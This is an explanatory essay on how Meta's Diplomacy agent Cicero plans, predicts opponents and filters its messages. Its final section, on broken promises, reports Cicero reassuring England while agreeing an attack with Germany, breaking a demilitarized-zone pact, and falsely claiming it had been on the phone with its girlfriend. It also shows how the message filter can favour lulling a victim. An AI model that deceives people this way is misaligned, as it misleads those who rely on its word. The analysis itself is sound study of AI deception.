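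Cicero then predicts the other players' orders, one player at a time. For France, it computes an anchor policy for both Cicero and France from their conversation, the board and the recent orders. It then runs DiL-piKL for 256 rounds with these two players. In each round, the network that needs less compute fills in plausible orders for the remaining five players, given what Cicero and France do, and the value function estimates the score of the resulting position. Cicero repeats this process for each of the other five players.

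The team chose this pairwise method because conversations in Diplomacy are private. Suppose Cicero plays Italy and has agreed with Austria on a secret move to Venice. If the planner computed all seven policies together from everything Cicero knows, its predicted France would prepare for the move, which the real France can't do because it hasn't heard of the plan. In the pairwise calculation, the anchor policy for Italy comes only from what Italy and France have said to each other, so the predicted France responds to what France has reason to expect from Italy.

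Cicero gets the right result for France by leaving the Austrian messages out of the calculation. It has no statement like "France doesn't know about Venice", which a person might use to keep track of this. If Austria has told France about Venice, Cicero's prediction for France will not reflect this unless France gives some sign of it.

The six separate predictions leave out the fact that the other players talk to each other too. Germany may have agreed to support a French army into either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero doesn't know which. If it treated the French and German orders as independent, it would often expect Germany to support a move into one region while France moved into the other. To correct this, the planner samples 1,000 combinations of actions for the six other players from the separate predictions and gives each combination a weight:

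w(a) = P(a₁, …, a₆) / (P(a₁) × … × P(a₆))

Here P comes from the network that ignores the conversation and learned to predict all players' orders together. The weight is above 1 if the six actions occur together more often than they would by chance.

In an invented example, France moves to either the Ruhr or Munich, and Germany supports a move to one of them. The network gives a 45% probability to both choosing the Ruhr, 45% to both choosing Munich, and 5% to each of the two mismatches. Each player chooses each region half the time, so every combination would have a probability of 25% if their choices were independent. The two matching combinations therefore get a weight of 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8, and the mismatches get 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. Suppose Cicero's separate predictions are 60% for France moving to the Ruhr and 50% for Germany supporting a move there. If these were independent, the orders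 would match half the time. After reweighting, they match 90% of the time, with 54% for the Ruhr and 36% for Munich, so a supported attack is likely but its target is still uncertain.

Finally, Cicero chooses its own action by the best-response rule. It picks the action a that maximizes

V(a) + λ × log τ(a)

where V(a) is Cicero's expected score for a, averaged over the weighted combinations, and τ(a) is the action's probability under Cicero's own anchor policy. Here λ is 0.003. If England were choosing by this rule in the earlier example, withdrawing would get 0.150 + 0.003 × log 0.9, about 0.1497, and attacking would get 0.160 + 0.003 × log 0.1, about 0.1531. The rule would choose the attack. At anchor probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an action needs to be worth only about 0.007 more to win against the habitual one.

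Five of the six λ values that Cicero uses to predict other players are larger than the 0.003 it uses for its own actions, so it predicts that they will follow the conversation more closely than it does. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the smaller value lets Cicero deviate from the action people would most likely choose in its place when that action is poor. The λ term mostly decides between actions of similar value, favoring the one that fits what Cicero has said. Only this term in the rule gives Cicero's own words any direct weight, so a modest gain in expected score can outweigh a promise.

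The same rule is the main protection against Russia's trick. After the false thanks, the network puts 85% on Belgium. If it put 5% on Norway (an invented figure), Norway would need to be worth about 0.0085 more than Belgium for Cicero to go there anyway. The researchers state that planning "eliminates this weakness". That may be too strong, since the message could still decide between two moves of nearly equal value, but Russia could no longer talk Cicero into a clearly bad move.

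### The value function and the missing conversations

All these calculations depend on the value function. The team could have trained it on human games alone, but the webDiplomacy data contain only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is weak evidence about the value of any one position in the middle of it. Self-play can produce as many games as computing time allows. But if the program drifts toward its own conventions, as DORA did, its value estimates become wrong for games with people.

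The team therefore used planning with an anchor during self-play too. On every turn, the program computed a policy that was better than the current one but still close to human play, and played an action from it. Training moved the value estimate for the current position toward the average estimate for the positions this policy would lead to. The anchor policy stayed fixed so that the program could improve while still playing like people.

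In real games, players agree on moves in conversation, and an estimate that left this out would be wrong. A German army next to a weak Russian center is worth more if Austria is likely to support it. The programs could write and read messages in every training game, but Bakhtin and colleagues say that simulating conversations would take an extremely large amount of computation. They also saw that it might not be necessary, because human conversations already affect the orders. When players agree on an attack, one orders the move and another orders the support in the same turn. A network that learns to predict all seven players' orders together will learn that these orders go together, even though it never receives a message.

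Ordinary piKL has a separate anchor policy for each player, which would lose this information. The team developed a variant called CoShar piKL (for "correlated and shared") with one anchor policy for all players together. It gives a joint action a, the combination of everyone's actions, a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ)

where the sum runs over the players i. The formula is the same as before, except that τ is now the probability of the whole combination.

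Suppose Germany can attack Warsaw or not, and Austria can support the attack or not. The numbers are again invented. In human games, Germany attacks with Austria's support 40% of the time, and 40% of the time there is neither an attack nor support. Germany attacks without support in 10% of cases, and in the other 10% Austria supports an attack that Germany doesn't make. The attack is worth 0.01 more to Germany than staying put, Austria is indifferent, and λ is 0.03. CoShar piKL raises the probability of a supported attack to about 47% and that of an unsupported one to about 12%. Austria still supports 80% of German attacks, as in the human games. With separate anchors, each player's anchor would give each action a 50% probability, and Austria would support only half of the attacks.

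Cicero's training represents alliances only as moves that occur together more often than by chance. The joint policy does not record any agreement between, for example, Germany and Austria. The correlation between two players' moves depends on the position and recent orders, so it can be stronger if they have just supported each other than if they have just fought.

CoShar piKL was too slow to use in training because seven players with 35 possible actions each have more than 64 billion combinations of actions. The team trained with a simplified version, Correlated Best Response, which takes a single small step toward the CoShar policy on each turn instead of computing all the rounds. It samples each player's actions separately and reweights them to account for correlation, much as Cicero does during play.

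The team compared value functions by putting them into otherwise identical programs. Against six programs that coordinated their moves, the program with Cicero's value function scored 55%, while one whose value function came from self-play with separate anchors scored 47%. Against a mixed population of programs that each chose their moves independently, the program with Cicero's value function scored 22% and the other scored 26%. Both differences are several times the standard errors, and they fit the explanation that Cicero's value function learned to expect coordination.

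Self-play also improved Cicero's overall performance. When the team replaced its value function with one trained only on human games, Cicero's average score against six imitating programs fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

The value function doesn't take messages as input, so it gives the same estimate for two positions with the same board and recent orders, even if Cicero has just broken its word to a neighbor in one of them. The estimate reflects the harm a broken promise does to Cicero only as far as that harm shows in the board and orders.

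### Three replies to a peace offer

In the Channel example from the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues gave Cicero, playing France, three different replies from England to its peace offer. The board and the value function were the same in all three cases, so only the reply could change the predictions.

After the friendly reply, in which England agreed to leave if the French fleet went back to the North Atlantic, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that England would withdraw. It predicted an attack with about 90% probability after the hostile reply, in which England complained about trust.

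The paper gives only the final probabilities, but the earlier example shows how they could arise. Suppose that attacking is worth 0.01 more to England than withdrawing, whichever reply it sends, and that λ is 0.03. If the anchor policy puts 10% on an attack after the friendly reply, piKL raises this to 13%, leaving 87% for a withdrawal, close to the published figure. If the anchor policy puts 87% on an attack after the hostile reply, piKL raises this to 90%. In both cases, piKL multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.40. The predictions differ only because the anchor policy gives an attack a different probability after each reply. It does so because people who write that they can't trust someone usually don't withdraw their fleet at that player's request.

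England's distrust reaches Cicero's plan only through the action model, which turns England's words into probabilities of English orders. The planner receives a high probability of an attack, and it would receive the same number if England had announced the attack cheerfully or if the position had made it obvious. The planner doesn't store the distrust for later turns. The distrust can affect a later prediction if the message is still in the action model's input, which holds at most 2,048 tokens, including the position and the orders, but the network has to infer the message's significance again.

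In the third case, England agrees to leave the Channel but asks France in return to move its army in Kiel to Munich and its army in Holland to Belgium. The paper describes this England as trying to take advantage of Cicero. Cicero moves its fleet back to the North Atlantic but keeps the armies on the coast, because giving up Kiel and Holland would leave it too vulnerable. It doesn't need to judge whether England is sincere. An agreement makes the requested moves more likely under Cicero's own anchor policy, but the best-response rule gives that policy little weight, and the moves have a low expected score.

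These three examples were selected, but the team also looked across the 40 games against people and counted how often Cicero and another player supported each other's moves and the supported move then took place. This happened 2.6 times per game with the orders Cicero submitted. It would have happened 2.1 times with the orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before any conversation, and 1.6 times with the orders of a strong program that ignores conversation. The human players reached 3.5. Conversation therefore made Cicero's orders more cooperative, though Cicero still coordinated less than people did.

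In simulated games against six imitating programs, reading messages seemed to help Cicero even when it didn't write any. A silent Cicero averaged 13.7% when it used incoming messages in its planning and 10.8% when it ignored them. The standard errors are a little over one point each, so the difference could be partly luck.

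## Predicting the effect of a message

Cicero starts planning from the messages that players have already exchanged. When it writes a new message, it also has to consider the effect that message would have, which it does partly by writing several versions and predicting how the recipient would move after reading each one.

### What to ask for

An intent contains an action for Cicero and an action for the recipient. Cicero's action is the one it plans to play this turn, and it is the same in messages to all six other players. The planner could have supplied several possible plans, but the researchers wanted Cicero's messages to match its orders. Bakhtin and colleagues write that using only the planned action makes Cicero as honest and as good at coordinating as possible, but risks revealing an attack to its victim.

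The recipient's half takes more work. Suppose Cicero plays England, plans to convoy an army to Belgium and is about to write to Germany. piKL has already produced a predicted policy for Germany. For each German action in that policy, the planner estimates Cicero's score if Germany plays the action and Cicero carries out its own plan. If the planner always proposed the action with the highest score, Cicero would often ask Germany to give up a supply center for nothing. It therefore considers only actions that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one:

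π(a) ≥ 0.1 × max π(a′)

An action has to meet this condition under two distributions, one of which is piKL's policy for Germany. That policy mixes several player types, so it gives a reasonable probability both to the moves people usually make after such a conversation and to the moves that would benefit Germany. A good move that Germany has overlooked can therefore qualify.

The other distribution comes from the *imitation intent model*, a network that predicts what the next message in a conversation will propose. The researchers trained it on human messages and the intents they had attached to them. Combined with the language model, it reproduces the way people write:

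P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

Here x is the situation, y is the message, and the sum runs over the possible intents z. A program that drew an intent from P(z | x) and passed it to the language model would imitate both the proposals people make and their wording. Cicero keeps the language model but lets the planner choose z. The condition limits that choice to proposals a person might make in the same situation, so the language model's training data includes similar examples.

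With invented numbers, and with each German action described by its main order, the choice might look like this.

| German action | piKL probability | Imitation intent probability | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich holds | 50% | 45% | 0.150 |
| Holland supports England into Belgium | 20% | 30% | 0.180 |
| Holland supports France into Belgium | 19% | 18% | 0.130 |
| Munich attacks Burgundy | 8% | 2% | 0.190 |
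| Denmark left open to England | 3% | 5% | 0.210 |

Leaving Denmark open would help Cicero most, but that action fails under piKL because its probability of 3% is less than a tenth of 50%. The attack on Burgundy passes under piKL but fails under the imitation intent model, because people seldom propose it in this position. Support into Belgium has the highest score of the three remaining actions, so Cicero asks Germany for that, although it predicts that Germany will leave its unit in Munich where it is.

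Once an action has passed, its probability has no further effect. If piKL gave the support a probability of 6% instead of 20%, Cicero would still ask for it. The planner also doesn't estimate at this stage whether the request would change Germany's mind.

If no action passes under both distributions, the planner takes the most probable one from the imitation intent model. It also adds one action sampled from this model to the shortlists for Cicero and the recipient, so that planning always considers an action that suits the conversation. Orders for future turns come from the imitation intent model alone, because the researchers thought the future board too uncertain to justify the extra computing time.

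### Scoring eight candidate messages

A message can fit its intent and still harm Cicero. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who honestly announces "rock" will lose. To catch such messages, they built a value-based filter, which works as follows:

1. The language model writes eight messages for the same intent.
2. The filter adds one of them to the conversation as if Cicero had sent it, and the action model computes a new anchor policy.
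3. piKL uses the new anchor policy to predict the recipient's policy again, with the same two-player calculation as in ordinary planning.
4. The filter calculates Cicero's expected score if it plays its planned action against that policy. This score is the value of the message.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for the other seven messages, the filter compares the highest and lowest values. If they differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it drops the three messages with the lowest values. Cicero then chooses at random among the rest.

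In the Channel example, Cicero plays France and plans to turn inland, which is worth 20% of the points if England leaves the Channel and 8% if England attacks. If England leaves with probability p after a message, that message is worth 8 + 12p percent of the points. The messages and probabilities here are invented.

| Candidate message to England | Chance that England leaves | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
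| "I'll pull my fleet back if you pull yours." | 80% | 17.6% | kept |
| "Shall we call this off? Russia is wide open for you." | 78% | 17.4% | kept |
| "Let's stop wasting fleets on each other." | 75% | 17.0% | kept |
| "Are you still talking to Germany?" | 70% | 16.4% | kept |
| "What are your plans this turn?" | 69% | 16.3% | kept |
| "Italy is after me, so I need quiet in the Channel." | 62% | 15.4% | dropped |
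| "You've been impossible to work with." | 58% | 15.0% | dropped |
| "All my armies are heading for Italy this turn." | 52% | 14.2% | dropped |

The last message does the most damage because it changes the anchor policies for both France and England. The action model now assigns a higher probability to French armies leaving the coast. This raises the value piKL calculates for an English attack, so piKL predicts the attack with higher probability. As in ordinary planning, the predicted England responds to what the conversation suggests about France's plans, not to France's actual plan.

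The highest and lowest values in the table differ by 0.034, where a whole game is worth 1. This is well above the threshold of 0.007, which is about a twentieth of an even share. The factor of 1.1 matters only for players in weak positions. For example, if the lowest value is 0.05, a gap of 0.005 is enough to trigger the filter.

The researchers set the thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When it acts, it drops three of eight messages, so it removes only about 6% of the messages it scores. The researchers wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the conversation too much, so they did not have Cicero send the top-ranked message every time.

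To test the ranking, the team asked Diplomacy experts to compare messages that the filter kept with messages that it dropped in 127 situations. When the experts had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, which is better than chance (p < 0.05). Because the test measured experts' preferences, it doesn't show whether recipients would have moved as predicted.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives some evidence on whether Cicero's messages persuaded people. In its 24 games with people, it counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient then ordered the suggested move and had not planned it before the negotiation. People followed 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions and 21.1% of suggestions from other people. Only about 8% of the messages from each side contained a suggestion, so these rates are based on roughly 60 successes for Cicero and 40 for people. About a fifth of the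 successes that the automatic detection reported were false. The players also knew beforehand that they would face a program, and by the end they could usually tell which opponents were Cicero, so some may have ignored good suggestions because they came from it. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that Cicero's scoring of messages made it persuasive.

### "Only through beliefs"

A more direct design would train a network to estimate Cicero's final score from the conversation, but the network would also learn from messages that correlate with success without causing it. If players who are already winning tend to write cheerfully, the network might rate cheerful messages highly for that reason alone.

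The researchers therefore let messages affect the expected score in only one way. A message changes the anchor policy, which changes the predicted orders, which in turn change the expected score. The phrase "only through beliefs" in the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* refers to this assumption, with "beliefs" meaning the predicted orders. Flattering England or making it suspicious has no effect on the expected score unless it changes those orders.

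The researchers say that this partially solves the problem of cause and correlation. The action model can still overestimate a message's effect, much as it did when Russia thanked England for an agreement that didn't exist. Suppose Cicero considers thanking Germany for agreeing to leave Denmark when Germany has agreed to no such thing, and that leaving would lower Germany's expected score by 0.05. If the message raises the anchor probability of leaving from 5% to 85%, piKL's prediction, combined across its six types, rises from about 1% to about 36%. This calculation uses invented probabilities and holds the scores fixed. piKL removes more than half of the false effect, but the message would still rank high among the eight. The filter's caution helps here, because a message with an inflated value has only a one-in-five chance of being sent.

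Simulated games show how much piKL reduces this kind of error. The team shortened Cicero's delays so that it sent about four times as many messages. Against six of the imitating programs, which tend to cooperate with whoever writes the most, Cicero's average score rose from 32.0% to 50.4%. Against six copies of Cicero, which plan with piKL, the same change raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, a difference of about one standard error or less.

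The content of messages between copies of Cicero also seems to matter little. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Cicero played 180 games against itself, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. In some games they could send only messages about moves, and in others they sent random messages from old games. The copies that discussed moves gained 0.2 more supply centers than those that sent random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

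### Checking messages against the plan

The language model occasionally writes a message that contradicts its intent. The researchers built the intent-correspondence filter to detect this. It compares the probability of Cicero's planned action for the current turn under the action model with and without the candidate message, and rejects the message if it lowers that probability by more than a small margin. The threshold was −0.005. If the threshold applies to the plain difference between the probabilities, as the description suggests, a fall from 40% to 39% is enough for rejection.

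Suppose Cicero plans to attack Denmark and the language model writes "Don't worry, I'll stay out of Denmark". People who write this usually do stay out, so the action model gives an attack a lower probability and the filter rejects the message. The researchers say the aim is to reinforce the partner's perception that Cicero will do what it intends. Cicero uses the action model's probability as a proxy for that perception. The probability reflects what people usually do after such a conversation, and includes no separate estimate of how this particular partner reads the message.

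The researchers set the filter's threshold using 1,013 messages from five games, of which experts had marked 20 as contradicting their intents. The filter caught 13 of these (65%). It also rejected 24% of the other 993, about 238 messages, so about one rejection in nineteen was a contradiction. Wrongly rejecting a message does little harm, because the language model can write another. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games that Cicero played against itself found that most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but that many were poor or "generic waffle". The expert found no case where the filter had blocked a contradiction that would have helped Cicero. In the league games, the filter rejected 18.78% of generated messages.

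The two filters use different predictions, so they tend to remove different messages to a player Cicero plans to attack. A false promise lowers the probability of the planned attack, so the correspondence filter tends to reject it. An honest warning lets the victim prepare, so the value-based filter ranks it low. The messages most likely to survive say little about the attack, such as a question about a third player. This only partly explains the silences that Markus Zijlstra remembers, because the researchers say the value-based filter always keeps five of the eight messages. Either those five failed other checks or he remembers a stricter version. Some false promises still passed both filters.

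### Deciding whether to write

Cicero also has to choose whether to send a message at all. A player who rarely writes gains few allies, but a program that writes too often can produce repetitive or nonsensical text and may reveal that it is a program. The researchers trained a *message scheduler* to imitate the timing of human players. For each possible recipient, it predicts how long a person in Cicero's position would wait before writing, or predicts that they would write nothing more this turn.

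The training examples came from the gaps between messages. If France wrote to England 40 seconds after last sending or receiving a message, the example for England is 40 seconds, and the examples for the other five players record only that France waited at least 40 seconds. But webDiplomacy had not recorded when turns began and ended, and the scheduler often planned messages too close to the deadline or after it. In the league, Cicero therefore used only the prediction of whether to write. It sent the message after 15 seconds, or once it had finished planning and writing if that took longer.

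In 59 situations, annotators judged whether an incoming message needed a reply. The team set Cicero to reply unless the scheduler gave silence a probability of at least 75%. With this threshold, the scheduler agreed with the annotators in 92% of the situations. It might be less accurate on new ones, because the team tuned the threshold on these 59.

The scheduler predicts what people do in Cicero's place, not how the recipient would react to a message or to being ignored. Its input doesn't include Cicero's intent, so it could recommend silence even when Cicero needed someone's support. Average human players also write too little. The top 5% of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average.

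The researchers made up for these weaknesses with two fixed rules. In the first two years of a game, Cicero tries to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tries to write to any player with whom its initial plan involves cooperation, meaning that one supports or convoys the other's units or both attack the same opponent. In this later period, the second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns but accounted for less than about 16% of messages. Any strategic judgment about when to approach an ally comes from these rules and from the habits of the people in the data.

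### The missing replies

Bakhtin and colleagues published an exchange from a test game in which Cicero, playing France, argued with one of the paper's authors, who was playing Turkey. Both wanted Tunis, and Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey objected that those targets were impossible, Cicero listed the fleet moves that would get Turkey to Rome by the fall, and Turkey gave in. A person who argued like this might have expected the objection and had an answer ready.

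During planning, Cicero predicts the recipient's orders from a candidate message without generating the reply the recipient might send first. When Turkey objected, Cicero planned and wrote its next message from the conversation, which now included the objection.

The researchers list all of Cicero's networks and their uses, and none of them predicts incoming messages during play. The self-play training had no messages, and the short simulations that adjust λ contain only orders. Other players' words appear in three places outside planning. In simulated games between versions of the program, the opposing programs wrote real replies. The "lie score" used the probability that a player would complain on the next turn, but only to clean the training data. When the researchers labeled human messages, they inserted the same sentence of agreement every time, whatever the recipient was likely to answer.

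Cicero's networks could have made such predictions, at least roughly. The language model was trained on messages by all seven players, so it could draft England's next message from England's point of view. The imitation intent model could estimate what that message would propose. During play, Cicero used both only for its own messages. To simulate England's reply properly, it would need England's private conversations with the other five players. Time was another obstacle, since generating a single message already took 10 to 30 seconds.

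The lack of simulated replies matters most for questions. In the earlier example of France's choice in the Channel, turning inland and staying on the coast are both worth 14% if the chance that England leaves is one half. If France could ask England what it will do and rely on the answer, it would turn inland half the time and get 20%, and stay the other half and get 14%, for an average of 17%. The question is therefore worth 3 percentage points. The value-based filter can't count this gain, because it keeps Cicero's planned action fixed and counts only changes in England's orders. Cicero can still use the answers to the questions it happens to ask.

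For the league's five-minute turns, the team also relaxed the rule that Cicero replans after every message it sends or receives. A separate copy of the program handled the conversation with each player, and only messages from that player could interrupt it. Each copy's plan could therefore be slightly out of date about the other players. If no new message had arrived, Cicero reused the same intent for several messages.

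### Effects beyond the current turn

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its longer-term relationships with other players, and they suggest that doing so might let it use conversation more strategically. The filter's focus on this turn's orders is part of that limitation.

Cicero's value function estimates final scores, so if a message persuades Germany to support an attack that captures a center, the estimate includes the center's benefit in later years. But Cicero counts a message's later effects only if they follow from this turn's orders.

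If Cicero, playing England, learns that Germany will attack Russia in Sweden and Russia cannot defend itself, warning Russia would change no orders this turn, so the filter would give the warning the same value as small talk. A human player might send it anyway, because Russia will soon find out that it was true and may be more willing to help England the next year. Likewise, the filter would not penalize an insult that changes no orders this turn, even if the recipient will remember it.

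If Cicero did send the warning, it might still benefit later. As long as the message remained in the action model's input, it could raise the predicted probability that Russia would help in a later turn, and Cicero would use that prediction in its planning. Cicero can respond to goodwill from its earlier messages, but its planner can't choose a message in order to create goodwill.

Cicero's planning method doesn't include any strategy for winning over a player whose support it will need later in the game, although Meta's *CICERO* (2022) says the program can deduce such a need and then "craft a strategy to win that person's favor". Cicero's messages can easily give the impression that it has such a strategy. In another published test game, Cicero played Austria, and when Italy asked about long-term plans, it recommended a "lepanto", a well-known Italian attack on Turkey by sea that takes several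 turns to prepare. People often give this advice in the games the language model learned from. The intent behind Cicero's message could include orders only up to the next movement turn.

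## Cicero's broken promises

Cicero's planner takes messages into account, including Cicero's own promises, only through the orders that players are likely to give after them. A promise makes the promised orders somewhat more attractive to the planner, but it can still choose others. Cicero's designers described it as an honest player, but critics who later read its games found that it had broken agreements with people, and called this deception. The two sides disagree mostly about what Cicero was planning when it made those agreements. The designers documented how it plans, so we can work out which explanations the design allows.

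### The plot, the broken alliance and the girlfriend

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the transcripts of Cicero's games. They count a commitment as honest only if the player means it when making it and then acts on it. They present cases in which Cicero made commitments that it did not mean or did not keep.

In a game against people, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England against any invasion of that sea. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that everything was ready for the attack, writing that "England thinks I'm supporting him". Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because they think Cicero never intended to keep its promise to England.

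In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area both would keep their units out of, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia, a human player with whom it had a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had thought Russia would "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray Austria.

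In the last case, Cicero made a false statement about itself rather than a promise. Its servers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when Cicero came back, a human player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

### The team's defense

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had reached human-level performance while controlling Cicero's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, claimed in 2022 that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". He explained that its messages matched the moves it was planning at the time, although its plans sometimes changed.

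The team repeated this in a public question session in December 2022, where it posted as MetaAI_Official. One member wrote that Cicero doesn't always do what it has discussed because "it may change its mind about what moves to make", but that it doesn't lie to mislead opponents. He added that the best human players rarely lie, because lying destroys the trust they have built. Another member, Andrew Goff, said Cicero only ever lied "by accident". The team could look at Cicero's plans during play, and Goff said "you could see when it sent messages it meant them" and that it changed its plan afterward. Meta AI's page about Cicero presents honesty as one of the program's strengths.

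Cicero "means" a promise if its plan contains the promised orders when it sends the message. It "changes its mind" if it later computes a plan that doesn't contain them. The evidence in the Cicero paper is mainly about whether Cicero means its messages, because experts judged whether the messages fitted its plan. The paper doesn't report how many promises Cicero kept in its 40 league games.

### What a promise weighs

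Cicero's best-response rule adds λ × log τ(a), with λ at 0.003, to an action's expected score V(a), where τ(a) is the action's anchor probability. If one action keeps a promise and another breaks it, Cicero breaks the promise when

V(break) − V(keep) > λ × log(τ(keep) / τ(break))

Suppose, using invented figures, that after the conversation the anchor policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to keeping the promise and 0.1 to breaking it. The right-hand side is then 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.0066. The average score in a game is 1/7, or about 0.143, so a gain of less than a twentieth of an average score would be enough for Cicero to break the promise.

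The table gives the price for other anchor probabilities.

| Anchor probability of keeping the promise | Gain needed to break it | As a share of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.0025 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 0.0066 | 4.6% |
| 99% | 0.0138 | 9.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.0207 | 14.5% |

Part of this penalty has nothing to do with the promise. If people in the same position would leave England alone 70% of the time without a promise and 90% of the time with one, the promise adds only about 0.004 to the penalty.

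A gain of 0.0066 is small on the board. In the final position with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, the player with five centers gets 10.5% of the points. If it had taken one center from the player with six, it would have got 15.1%, a gain of 0.046. On the last turn, then, Cicero would break a promise that it would keep nine times in ten under the anchor policy if doing so raised its chance of taking that center by about 14 percentage points.

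The rule also compares single actions, each of which covers all of a player's units. If the 90% is spread evenly over nine different actions that keep the promise, each has a probability of 10%. A single action that breaks the promise, also at 10%, then needs no extra gain to compete with them. In most positions there are also several ways to break a promise, so the odds between similar actions probably stay closer to nine to one. Still, the extra gain needed to break a promise depends on how the probability is spread across actions as well as on how firmly Cicero made the promise.

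For a human player, losing trust would be another drawback, but Cicero's rule has no term for it. The team's explanation for why good players are honest therefore can't fully account for Cicero's honesty.

### How an honest promise can lead to an attack

A promise can also make betrayal more profitable. When Cicero promises peace, its planner predicts that the other player will be more likely to leave a border open, which makes an attack more attractive.

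Suppose Cicero, playing France, considers attacking England. Compared with keeping the peace, the attack gains 0.05 if England leaves its coast open and loses 0.02 if England guards it. Before they talk, Cicero predicts that England will leave the coast open with a probability of 20%. The attack is then worth

0.2 × 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.02 = −0.006

compared with peace, so Cicero plans peace. It writes to England that it won't attack. The message fits the plan and passes the filter that compares the two.

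Cicero now plans again, as it does after every message. With the promise and a friendly reply in the conversation, suppose that it predicts an open coast with a probability of 60%. The attack is now worth

0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.02 = +0.022

which is more than the 0.0066 that the promise weighs. The new plan is to attack, although nothing has happened except that England seems to have believed Cicero. In this example, the plan changes as soon as the predicted probability of an open coast passes 38%.

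These figures are invented. The effect would be somewhat smaller in the real calculation, because piKL predicts that England will allow for a possible French attack.

The example still shows how Goff and his critics could both describe the same game correctly. The program's log shows a promise that matched the plan when it was sent, while the transcript shows Cicero reassuring a player and then attacking them. This can happen regularly because each new plan takes advantage of the trust that the last message created. Only Cicero's logged plans could show how often it happened in real games.

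Cicero had many opportunities for such a reversal. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per league game, or about 18 in each of the 16 turns with negotiation. The league version replanned somewhat less often than once per message, but it usually still recalculated its plan several times after making a promise early in a turn.

A person who changes their mind can warn the other player, but none of the components that Bakhtin and colleagues describe checks whether a new plan breaks an earlier promise. None prompts Cicero to write a correction either. If the language model drafted a warning, the value-based filter would tend to rank it low. Cicero therefore usually leaves the other player relying on a plan it has dropped.

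### Was the North Sea pact a change of mind?

The demilitarized zone fits this pattern well. Cicero agreed to it and then proposed an attack, as would happen if its plan had changed. Park and colleagues argue that the North Sea case is different, because Cicero planned with Germany to betray England before making its pact with England.

The order of the messages doesn't rule out a change of plan. Cicero keeps a plan only until its next calculation, when the planner starts again from the board and the conversations. The old plan affects the new one only through the messages it led to, so Cicero could have planned to attack, then to defend England, and then to attack again. The argument would be close to decisive if a person had done this, because someone who has just agreed to a plot normally still intends to carry it out when they reassure the victim.

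But that explanation requires two reversals in quick succession. Cicero's agreement with Germany was also still in the conversation, which should have made the attack more probable under the anchor policy. If the anchor policy favored the attack by 0.9 to 0.1, Cicero would have switched to defending England only if defending was worth at least 0.0066 more than attacking.

The simpler explanation is that the plan never changed. The intent behind a message to England contains orders for France and England only, so it wouldn't include a German attack on the North Sea. If Cicero's own orders kept its units out of the fight, they would be consistent with both the encouragement to Germany and a friendly message to England.

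The promise to England was also conditional, and an intent can't express a condition. All players submit their orders at the same moment, so Cicero has to decide whether to order a French fleet to support England before it knows whether anyone will invade the North Sea that turn. The language model could have written "if anyone invades, I'll defend you" from an intent that contained no such support. The correspondence filter probably wouldn't have rejected the message, since an offer of help need not make the planned French orders less probable. In that case, Cicero never had a plan to defend England, and the team's explanation fails for this message.

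The language model could have learned to write such a promise by imitating people. Its input includes Cicero's conversations with all six other players, so the agreement with Germany was in its input when it wrote the message to England. People often reassure a player they are privately plotting against, and the training data contained many such conversations.

A third explanation is that Cicero did plan to support the German attack and the language model contradicted the plan. The filter should catch this, but it missed 7 of the 20 contradictions in the team's test.

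| Explanation | Cicero's plan when it wrote to England | Did the plan contain the promised defense? |
|---|---|---|
| The plan changed twice | Defend England | Yes |
| The promise fell outside the intent | Orders that neither defend nor attack England | No |
| The message contradicted the intent | Help Germany attack | No |

All three explanations are inferences from Cicero's design. The intents Cicero had computed when it sent these messages would show which is right, but Park and colleagues argue from the messages, and Goff's remark was about Cicero's play in general. The second seems the most likely because it needs the fewest coincidences.

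Park and colleagues also overstate Cicero's abilities when they write that it planned in advance to build a fake alliance. Its planner chooses only the current turn's orders, so it can't plan to befriend England now and attack it later.

The value-based filter has a similar but weaker effect. When Cicero's plan benefits from an unprepared England, messages that reassure England score higher. Suppose three of eight candidate messages reassure England and score best. Without the filter, Cicero would send one of them with a probability of 3/8, or 37.5%. If the filter drops the three worst candidates, the probability rises to 3/5, or 60%. The filter acts only occasionally, but when it does, it selects messages for their effect on the victim's moves.

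This is enough to bring Cicero close to meeting the definition of deception in *AI Deception*, which is the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The definition deliberately doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals. Cicero could therefore deceive people even if Lewis is right that it never intends to backstab. Phrases such as "never intended to keep" and "expert liar" suggest more than the definition requires. Whether deceit in the fuller sense needs an attitude, such as the wish to mislead, is a separate question.

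### Explanations without a plan behind them

Cicero told Russia that it attacked because it expected a betrayal. The planner may well have given a Russian attack a high probability, which would make this roughly true. But the language model doesn't receive the planner's predictions, so it had no access to the calculation that led to the attack and wrote what people tend to write when an ally asks why they attacked.

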